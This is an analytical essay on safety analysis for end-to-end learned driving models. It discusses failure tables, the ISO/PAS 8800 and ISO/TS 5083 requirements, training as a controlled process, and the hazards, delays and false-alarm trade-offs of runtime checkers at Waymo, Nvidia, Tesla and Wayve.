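The method would transfer easily to the mid-block crossing, with separate tests for approaching the woman, braking, waiting and moving off. But separate tests can miss hazards that depend on what happened earlier. Uber's software repeatedly discarded the woman's past positions over several seconds. A test that starts with the car 20 metres from her and the model's memory empty could not show how the model had handled her earlier positions. Testers therefore also need runs that continue from one phase to the next without clearing the model's memory.

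### Failure tables for learned representations

In *HySAFE-AI*, Pitale, Frtunikj and colleagues (2025), all at Nvidia, return to the older methods that STPA was meant to improve on. They adapt failure modes and effects analysis and fault trees to learned representations, which they call latent. They acknowledge that this is difficult because a network's failure is usually a statistical deviation rather than a part that stops working, millions of interacting numbers leave no clear chain of causes, and the model's behaviour changes with its surroundings.

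They address this by requiring a detailed view of the architecture and a table with entries for each block. Their reference design combines two published models, GAIA-2 and GenAD. An encoder compresses the camera images, a denoiser refines the compressed scene into a forecast, and a planner produces a path. For each block, they pair a typical AI failure, such as "hallucination", with a traditional guideword, such as "incorrect value", and describe what would happen on the road.

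Each entry gets a risk score, which is the product of three ratings from 1 to 10: severity, occurrence and how hard the failure is to detect. The joint highest score goes to the denoiser when engineers have quantised it, meaning that they store its numbers with fewer bits to save memory and computing time. Four bits allow only 16 values. If these run from 0 to 1.5 in steps of 0.1, a weak signal of 0.04 becomes 0 and one of 0.06 becomes 0.1. Pitale and colleagues are concerned that such errors could produce a phantom pedestrian on a motorway. They rate severity at 9 because the car might make a dangerous emergency manoeuvre, occurrence at 7 because unfamiliar inputs often cause trouble, and detection at 4 because a phantom can look plausible:

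9 × 7 × 4 = 252

The three ratings are expert judgements, and a small disagreement can change the ranking. An expert who rated occurrence at 5 would get 180, which puts the phantom below out-of-date training data, at 216. The ratings are also ranks, so a severity of 8 is not twice as bad as a severity of 4, and it is hard to say what a difference of 36 points means. Pitale and colleagues add a monitor, one of several runtime checkers they recommend, and lower the detection rating from 4 to 1, which reduces the score to 63. This score assumes that the monitor would catch nearly every phantom, and they did not run the monitor to get it.

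Quantisation is still a valuable entry because the model that engineers tested on a large computer may differ from the one in the car. This problem has a specific fix, which is to test the version that will run in the car. An analyst who treats the model as one controller could easily miss the problem.

The method is much weaker on interactions. Another entry with a score of 252 covers a block that mispredicts how other road users will move in unfamiliar conditions, which resembles the failed forecast in Tempe. But the entry attributes the problem to one failing block, whereas in an interface hazard every part works as designed. The fault tree combines failures in perception and planning, so it can show how two errors together cause a crash, but it has no natural way to represent two blocks that each behave in ways their designers accepted and are dangerous together.

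### What two ISO documents require

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually cited as ISO/PAS 8800, is the main international document on AI in production vehicles. It mainly covers machine learning but does not give details of particular methods such as deep neural networks.

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) restates the requirements of ISO/PAS 8800. Developers have to analyse the outputs of an AI system and, "where reasonably practicable", its architectural elements. The developer of a monolithic model might argue that analysing the model's internal elements is not practicable and therefore not required. The requirements for data have no such condition. Developers have to identify insufficiencies in their datasets, find the root causes, determine whether these could violate a safety requirement,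 and specify countermeasures. ISO/PAS 8800 does not require STPA. ISO's August 2024 draft has a worked STPA example, but in an informative annex, which gives guidance rather than requirements.

Hawkins illustrates the process with a component that detects road signs in Britain. It has to find stop signs in 95 per cent of images taken within 80 metres of one. When the developers compare their data with the conditions they need to cover, they find too few images of heavy rain and add synthetic ones. Their images come from Germany, so they also remove signs that British roads do not have, but this doesn't supply the British signs that German roads lack.

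The same data would create a further problem for a jointly trained model. A speed limit sign reading 50 means kilometres per hour in Germany and miles per hour in Britain. A sign detector only has to read the number, but a driving model that copied German drivers would learn to pass the sign at about 31 mph, well below the British limit. An analysis of the driving model's data therefore has to cover the recorded driving as well as the pictures.

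It is also difficult to connect requirements for the car to requirements for the model. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, point out that ISO/PAS 8800 requires this connection without giving a specific method, and assumes that developers have already analysed the whole vehicle. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) similarly objects that the standard assumes someone has translated the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the AI component, which has not been done for Level 3 systems. With a sign detector, engineers can at least attempt this by working out how far away the car must detect a stop sign. A monolithic model has no sign detector to which they could assign the 95 per cent. Its target is nearly the same as the target for the whole car, and engineers would need the enormous test sets that Shalev-Shwartz and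 Shashua calculated to confirm directly that the model meets it.

Developers may also leave a component out of the analysis. Under ISO 26262, the older standard for malfunctions, a component can be rated "quality management", which carries no special safety requirements. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, give the example of a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. Switching on in the wrong place gets this rating because the driver remains responsible. Yet a learned perception component could misjudge a road as suitable without malfunctioning, and their separate analysis of performance limits finds a hazard that could cause severe injury. They argue that such components need an AI safety analysis too.

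The second document, ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), covers Levels 3 and 4, so it excludes systems that a driver must constantly supervise. It also exempts systems that were already in use or under development when it was published in April 2025. Its guidance on AI safety is in an informative annex and, according to Pitale and colleagues, largely agrees with ISO/PAS 8800.

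ISO has marked both documents for revision. In March 2026 it abandoned one proposal to revise ISO/PAS 8800, and on 7 October it registered projects for a full international standard. Part 1 of *Road Vehicles — AI Safety* will define the terms, and Part 2 will set general requirements for any kind of AI. Later parts could cover machine learning. Work began in June on two companion reports, one on use cases and the other on methods and metrics. These projects are at an early stage, so developers still have to work from the 2024 text.

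### Training as a process that developers control

DeepSTPA, UniSTPA and the ISO requirements for data all treat training itself as a controlled process. Developers are the controllers. They choose the recordings, set the weights in the objective, and decide when to stop training and release the model. Their feedback comes from tests, cars on the road and customers. Their process model consists of their beliefs about what the recordings contain and what the network has learned.

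In the earlier crossing example, the model learned to brake half a second late because developers had raised the penalty for needless braking. An analyst who examines only the finished model can report the delay, but examining training as well allows a complete loss scenario. The developers raised the penalty because they heard about every uncomfortable stop, and they did not notice the effect on pedestrians because their tests contained almost no crossings. They can address this by rerunning the crossing tests after every change to the penalty, without having to find the delay inside the network.

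Developers can find missing data in much the same way. One constraint is that the car must brake while a pedestrian is walking into its path, so they can count how often their recordings show, for example, people crossing away from crosswalks, at night, or with bicycles. If they find almost none, they can see the problem before training.

But a controller also needs to know roughly what its commands will do, and this is hard for developers to predict. In the earlier calculation, ignoring every crossing added a thousandth as much to the average squared error as small everyday differences did. With a hundred times as many crossings in the recordings, it would still add only a tenth as much. Counting each existing crossing a hundred times as heavily has the same effect on the average. Too little data and a badly weighted objective, which Kou and colleagues list as separate causes, are therefore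 almost interchangeable in this calculation. But the two remedies may affect driving quite differently, because extra weight repeats the same few pedestrians, whom the network might memorise, while new recordings show it different people. Developers have to train and test both versions to find out.

Another problem is that any crash scene is rare if described in enough detail, so after a crash someone can always say that the training data contained too few scenes like it. Looking for gaps in the data is useful only if analysts can name the important ones in advance. One could test whether they can by giving them an inventory of a model's training data, asking them to predict where the model will fail, and comparing its performance in those scenes and in others in a closed-loop test. None of the three proposals includes such a test.

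Some learned hazards do not come from missing scenes in the training data. The cars that got stuck in Codevilla and colleagues' study had learned from plenty of examples of waiting at red lights, so a search for missing scenes would have found nothing wrong with those recordings. The analyst would have had to notice that the objective rewarded copying the driver and that the model could do this from its speed input without using its view of the road. Developers can check for this in any new model because they choose both the objective and the inputs, but they know to check largely because earlier models failed in this way.

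## Runtime checkers and readable intermediate outputs as new interfaces

Analysts can write complete loss scenarios for interfaces they can name, and several developers now deliberately build such interfaces into jointly trained systems. Some have the model output a readable description of part of the scene. Others add a runtime checker, a separate onboard component that can reject or replace the driving model's planned path. Runtime checkers predate learned driving models. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the Simplex architecture, which pairs a high-performance controller with a simpler, verified one that takes over when the first is close to violating a safety condition. Engineers then have to verify only the simpler controller and the switch between the two.

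The August 2026 survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* concludes that practical end-to-end systems will probably need something similar, because most published work improves benchmark scores without providing formal guarantees. However, checkers and readable outputs are interfaces with their own rules, so they can introduce new interface hazards into a stack where joint training had removed the old ones.

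### Waymo's readable scene and validation layer

In December 2025, Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* described a driving model with three large parts. A sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. A vision-language model, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes from the camera images. For example, if a vehicle is on fire ahead, the vision-language model can send a signal that prompts the car to turn round, even though the lanes may be physically clear. A "world decoder" uses both outputs to produce a map, forecasts for other road users and trajectories for the car.

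The parts of Waymo's model pass learned representations to one another, and the training error propagates back through all of them. The model also outputs a compact, structured description of objects, their attributes and elements of the road. Waymo uses this readable description to check plans in the car, run simulations efficiently and evaluate the car's driving.

Waymo uses a separate validation layer, which it described in August 2026 as independent and AI-based, to check the trajectories its model produces. The layer compares every proposed path with physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that pure end-to-end systems could not meet Waymo's safety bar at its scale. He gave no supporting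 figures, and Axios points out that strict standards would also protect Waymo's lead over newer rivals.

"Independent" could mean that the layer is a separate program on the same computer, that it has its own computer, or that it has its own perception. Separate perception would matter most for a hazard like the one in Tempe, but Waymo's diagram gives some reason to doubt that the layer has it, because the world decoder also produces "signals for trajectory validation". If the validation layer relies on those signals, it gets some of its information from the network whose plans it checks.

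### Whether a readable output constrains the plan

Because each part of Waymo's model has a known function, engineers can test it separately. Understanding AI gives the example of checking that the sensor fusion module lists every object in a scene whose contents they know. How much engineers can infer from that test about the car's driving depends on how the list affects the plan.

| Connection | Effect on the plan | What a validator can conclude |
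|---|---|---|
| The planner receives only the list | Constrains it: an unlisted pedestrian cannot influence the path | If the list is right and the car still drives on, the fault lies after perception |
| The planner uses a learned representation, and the list is a by-product | Accompanies it | The network holds information about the pedestrian, but the planner may not use it |
| A checker tests the path against the list | Constrains it from outside, by ruling some paths out | No path that conflicts with a listed object reaches the brakes, provided the checker works |

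Waymo's design seems to combine a planner that uses learned representations with a checker that can use a readable list of objects in the scene. If a pedestrian is on that list, a validator can conclude that the checker had the information it needed to reject a path through her. The list does not show why the planner chose its path.

Bosch's design is harder to classify. In the talk that Yoshida reports, Mathias Pillin said the company can train the named blocks of its stack "in loops" or end to end. Bosch's *AI technologies for ADAS systems* calls this stack "system 1" and adds a "system 2", a model that combines images, language and action planning. If a ball rolls into the street, system 2 can anticipate that a child may follow. The company attributes the stack's interpretability to "architecture-guided training" without explaining how that works. If the planning block receives only readable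 objects, those objects constrain the plan. If it also receives learned features, the plan may not depend on the objects. The two systems create another interface, which needs a rule for whether the car slows when system 2 expects a child and system 1 detects only a ball.

The same question applies to written explanations of driving decisions. Nvidia's Alpamayo 2 Super, announced in August 2026, can explain its decisions in language, according to Nikkei Business. The journalist Ksenia Se, who rode in a Mercedes with Nvidia's software, asks how much of such an explanation is faithful and how much comes after the fact. If editing the explanation doesn't change the car's path, the explanation is only a by-product.

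### Nvidia's two stacks

Of Nvidia's two stacks, the end-to-end model does the core driving in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, a supervised system, and the classical one adds redundancy and guardrails, according to Nvidia. The company and its executives have described the join between the two in several ways:

- A diagram from Nvidia (2025) shows guardrails that use signs of anomaly and uncertainty. The car's control software receives either the validated end-to-end plan or the modular stack's fallback plan.
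- In January 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, described a "policy and safety evaluator" that returns to the simpler system when confidence is low, as TechInformed (2026) reports.
- Ali Kani, who runs Nvidia's automotive business, gave Se the example of a sign forbidding right turns on red. The learned model might find a gap and start to turn, and the classical stack would block it.
- At the September 2026 summit, Nvidia said that its arbitration layer judges both stacks' trajectories in real time.

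These may all be parts of one mechanism, but they would fail in different ways. A rule based on confidence misses mistakes made with high confidence. The learned model in the earlier Tempe example, trained on very few crossings, initially assigns a 99.9 per cent probability to a bicycle following its lane, so the rule would not trigger the fallback. A ban on turning works regardless of the model's confidence, but only if the classical stack has recognised the sign. Arbitration has to score two paths, and it could score the smoother path above the one that leaves more room.

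### The case for fewer parts

Tesla and Wayve prefer a single large model. Understanding AI attributes this to the "Bitter Lesson", the observation that in AI the best results often come from scaling up simple architectures. Wayve also hopes that one model, trained on data from many cars, will avoid much of the work of adapting to each new region or car model. In *Wayve's Embodied AI in Leonberg* (Dickmann, 2025), an engineer with two decades in driver assistance recalls that, with classical stacks, each such change meant redoing part of the engineering and the safety case.

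Tesla says in *Article 39*, its evidence for an exemption from European driver-assistance regulations, that fixed restrictions prevent its software from taking safe actions it has learned. This argument also applies to runtime checkers. If a car has to cross a solid line to give a cyclist room, a checker that enforces the line makes the car less safe.

Both companies nevertheless report separate safety components. Tesla lists automatic emergency braking, collision warnings and several lane-keeping functions. Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, said in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that developers cannot just add data and hope hallucinations go away. He wants an architecture that is safe by design but still end-to-end.

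How Wayve does this is mostly unknown. Understanding AI found a reference to an "Emergency Reflex" subsystem, whose learned representations Wayve enriches through simulation. That sounds more like part of the learned model than an outside checker. In March, Qualcomm (2026) announced a package that combines Wayve's driving model with a clearly separate component, Qualcomm's own Active Safety software, which carmakers already use. The package needs a rule for what happens when the model and the safety software disagree.

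The simpler designs therefore also have interfaces. Emergency braking differs from Waymo's layer mainly in timing. It acts when a collision is imminent, while a plan checker like Waymo's can reject a bad path before the car starts to follow it.

### How a working checker can cause a crash

A runtime checker can share the perception errors of the system it checks. At the last moment to brake in Tempe, a checker that used the software's own forecast would have found the car's lane clear and approved the plan, while one that used three seconds of raw lidar positions would probably have rejected it. *AutoAgent0* (October 2026), which proposes a rule-based verifier, names inaccurate scene context as a weakness of end-to-end planners and therefore gives its verifier extra perception tools.

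If the checker uses different information from the planner, it can reject a manoeuvre that was justified. Suppose the planner detects a pedestrian at the edge of the lane through its learned representation, but the readable list used by the checker omits her. The planner steers slightly over a solid line to give her room. The checker registers an illegal manoeuvre with nothing to justify it, so it substitutes a path that stays in the lane, towards her. This is an interface hazard, because every part has worked as designed if the list misses no more people than its designers accepted. A different rule would remove the hazard, such as slowing the car whenever the checker rejects a swerve.

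Runtime checking adds delay. *DriveVer* (2026) reports that its compact learned checker takes 80 milliseconds, during which a car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 1.6 metres. If it brakes that much later in the mid-block crossing example, a car that would have stopped exactly at the woman's path reaches it at 4.7 metres per second (17 km/h). The delay grows if the system also has to generate and check a replacement plan.

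A plan can also go out of date while it is in use. In *Steins;Gate Drive* (2026), a language model is too slow to plan at every step, so the car reuses each plan for up to about four seconds, long enough to travel 80 metres at about 20 metres per second. If the scene drifts too far from the forecast, the system drops the plan and uses a simple fallback. The threshold for this drift matters a lot, because a pedestrian turning towards the road changes the scene very little at first.

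A learned stack and a classical stack can produce plans that are each safe but conflict with each other. Suppose a van has stopped 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 12 metres per second. The learned stack plans to pass on the left and the classical stack on the right. If the arbiter chooses between them ten times a second and their scores are nearly equal, it may alternate, and the car will head for the middle of the van. TTTech Auto's *E/E Architectures on the Way to Level 4* describes a design in which the receivers, such as the brakes, select one output per cycle. This keeps two commands from acting at once but does not by itself stop the alternation. The arbiter could hold each choice for a second, but then it needs an exception for a cyclist who enters the chosen gap during that second.

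**Loss of state.** If the fallback stack starts only when the checker rejects a plan, it has no past positions for anyone on the road. This is the same hazard as Uber's track reset. If the tracker needs half a second to measure a pedestrian's speed, a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 10 metres in that time. Running both stacks all the time, as Nvidia does, avoids starting the fallback without any tracks, but the two stacks' memories can still differ. For example, the learned model might be holding the car for a pedestrian who has walked behind a van, while the fallback has already deleted her track. If control then passes to the fallback, the car moves off.

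A handover can also lose the current braking level. Suppose the car is slowing at 5 m/s² when the fallback takes over with a plan that starts from zero braking. Under Uber's old jerk limit of 5 m/s³, the car needs one second to return to that deceleration, and by then it is travelling 2.5 m/s faster than if it had kept braking at 5 m/s².

### Where to set the alarm

A checker that scores risk needs a threshold. Suppose the car produces ten plans a second, which is how often Wayve's model processes its inputs, according to Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*. If the checker wrongly rejects one safe plan in a million, the average time between needless interventions is

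1,000,000 ÷ 10 = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

A private owner might experience a needless intervention once a month, while a fleet of 1,000 robotaxis, each driving ten hours a day, would have about 360 a day.

Lowering the false-alarm rate usually means missing more dangerous plans. The table uses invented figures and an assumed rate of one dangerous plan in ten million.

| Threshold | Dangerous plans missed | Safe plans rejected | Hours between needless interventions | Needless interventions per danger caught |
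|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 2.8 | 100 |
| Middle | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million | 28 | 10 |
| Lenient | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 million | 280 | 1.1 |

At the middle setting, the checker correctly passes 999,999 of every million safe plans, but ten of every eleven interventions are still needless because dangerous plans are so rare. If each intervention means braking hard with another vehicle close behind, the checker may cause more crashes than it prevents.

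Uber had the same worry about false alarms when it introduced action suppression, and the developer of a checker will also be tempted to wait and see whether an alarm persists. How well this works depends on what causes the false alarms. If they occur at random, requiring two in a row would make them extremely rare and delay the response by only a tenth of a second. But a cloud of steam that looks like an obstacle can trigger the alarm for many plans in succession. A short wait would then filter out very little, although the 28-hour figure would be too pessimistic, since ten false alarms in a row would cause only one intervention. Waiting a full second would filter out more, but a car moving at 20 metres per second would travel 20 metres in that time, as it did in Tempe.

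Braking gently while the checker confirms a danger is better than waiting without braking. Suppose the car is travelling at 72 km/h and the checker needs half a second. Ignoring the delay in the brakes, the car stops in 38.6 metres if it waits and then brakes at 7 m/s², but in 34.1 metres if it brakes at 3 m/s² during the wait. A false alarm then slows the car by about 5 km/h, which the van behind can cope with much more easily than an emergency stop.

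She noticed some ghost braking (braking for no visible reason) during her ride in the Mercedes. She doesn't report whether the learned model or the safety stack caused it, so it cannot be counted against either.

### How often checkers intervene or fail

The closest thing to a public intervention rate comes from Tesla's European application. From January to October 2025, automatic emergency braking activated 67,434 times over about 1.91 billion miles that North American customers drove with Full Self-Driving. That is about once every 28,000 miles, or every 700 hours at an assumed average of 40 mph. A plan checker with a false-alarm rate of one in a million would intervene needlessly 25 times as often as Tesla's emergency braking activated for any reason.

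The count includes false alarms as well as real emergencies, and it cannot include emergencies in which the system should have braked but did not. Tesla points out that the rate is 73 to 84 per cent lower than in manual driving, depending on road type, and takes this as a sign of fewer near misses. That may well be right, but the rate would also be low if supervising drivers often braked first, or if emergency braking missed the same objects as the driving model.

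Tesla's European figures are weak evidence that the driver affects how often emergency braking activates. Its test drivers in Europe intervene as little as possible, and emergency braking activated 683 times per million miles on local roads, compared with 56 in North America. However, the European rate comes from only 37 activations across several software versions, and emergency braking in manual driving was also about twice as frequent on European local roads as on American ones.

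Waymo's descriptions of its validation layer don't include such a rate. Its 2026 recall over cars that drove at speed into freeway construction zones may be indirect evidence that the layer missed a hazard. Waymo had described the layer as part of its driving system in December 2025, so it was probably running in those cars and, if so, did not stop them. If perception failed to recognise the zone, a checker using the same perception could not have detected that the path entered a closed lane.

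Research results are no more reassuring. *DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) added safety constraints to a planner's training and safety guidance to its operation. Catastrophic failures on the NAVSIM benchmark fell by 48 per cent, leaving slightly more than half. Failures to stay on the drivable area fell by more than 65 per cent, perhaps because the edge of the road is easier to specify than other drivers' intentions. *Centaur* (2025), which proposes an alternative, criticises earlier fallback layers for needing heavy annotation or acting too conservatively. A correction can also create a new danger, as UniAD's optimiser did at the kerb.

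### How much of a checker STPA can cover

Supporters of checkers can reply that these interfaces are few and explicit, so engineers can analyse them in a way they cannot analyse the inside of a network. This is largely true of the interfaces themselves. A checker is a controller that issues a "reject" command, and an analyst can ask when that command would be missing, unnecessary, too late or too brief.

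In the crossing example, the fallback needs 34.6 metres to stop. The car travels another 1.6 metres during the check and up to 2 more while waiting for the next plan. So the checker has to reject any plan that does not brake for the woman by the time the car is about 38 metres from her path. Engineers can test this without inspecting the network's weights. They can also decide in advance which stack has priority, how long a choice lasts and which tracks pass to the fallback.

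The analysis grows with each added part. The learned model, the fallback stack, the emergency braking and the supervisor can each be braking or not, which makes 16 combinations, twice as many as without the fallback. That number is still manageable, but the rules inside a classical stack may not be. Se wonders whether regional laws and driving customs will lead to an endless layer of special cases.

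TTTech Auto treats the main driving system, the monitor and the fallback as separate units and assumes that any of them can fail in any way. Separating the hardware protects the car against a broken chip, but an interface hazard can still arise when all three units work.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework* notes that most runtime filters check only local safety, such as whether the next manoeuvre avoids a collision. A car in a slow queue could pass every such check and still stop on a railway crossing.

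The largest gap is inside the checker. An engineer can read the rule where Waymo's layer compares a path with a fixed physical limit. But Waymo also uses reinforcement learning in the layer, and if a learned part wrongly predicts that a pedestrian will stay on the kerb, the loss scenario ends at "The checker did not respond correctly". According to Nvidia, its guardrails are deterministic and rule-based, which gives an analyst more to read, though even fixed rules depend on the perception system's output. A simple checker is easier to analyse than a learned one, but it will probably judge pedestrians less well, so its developer has to accept more needless braking or more missed dangers.
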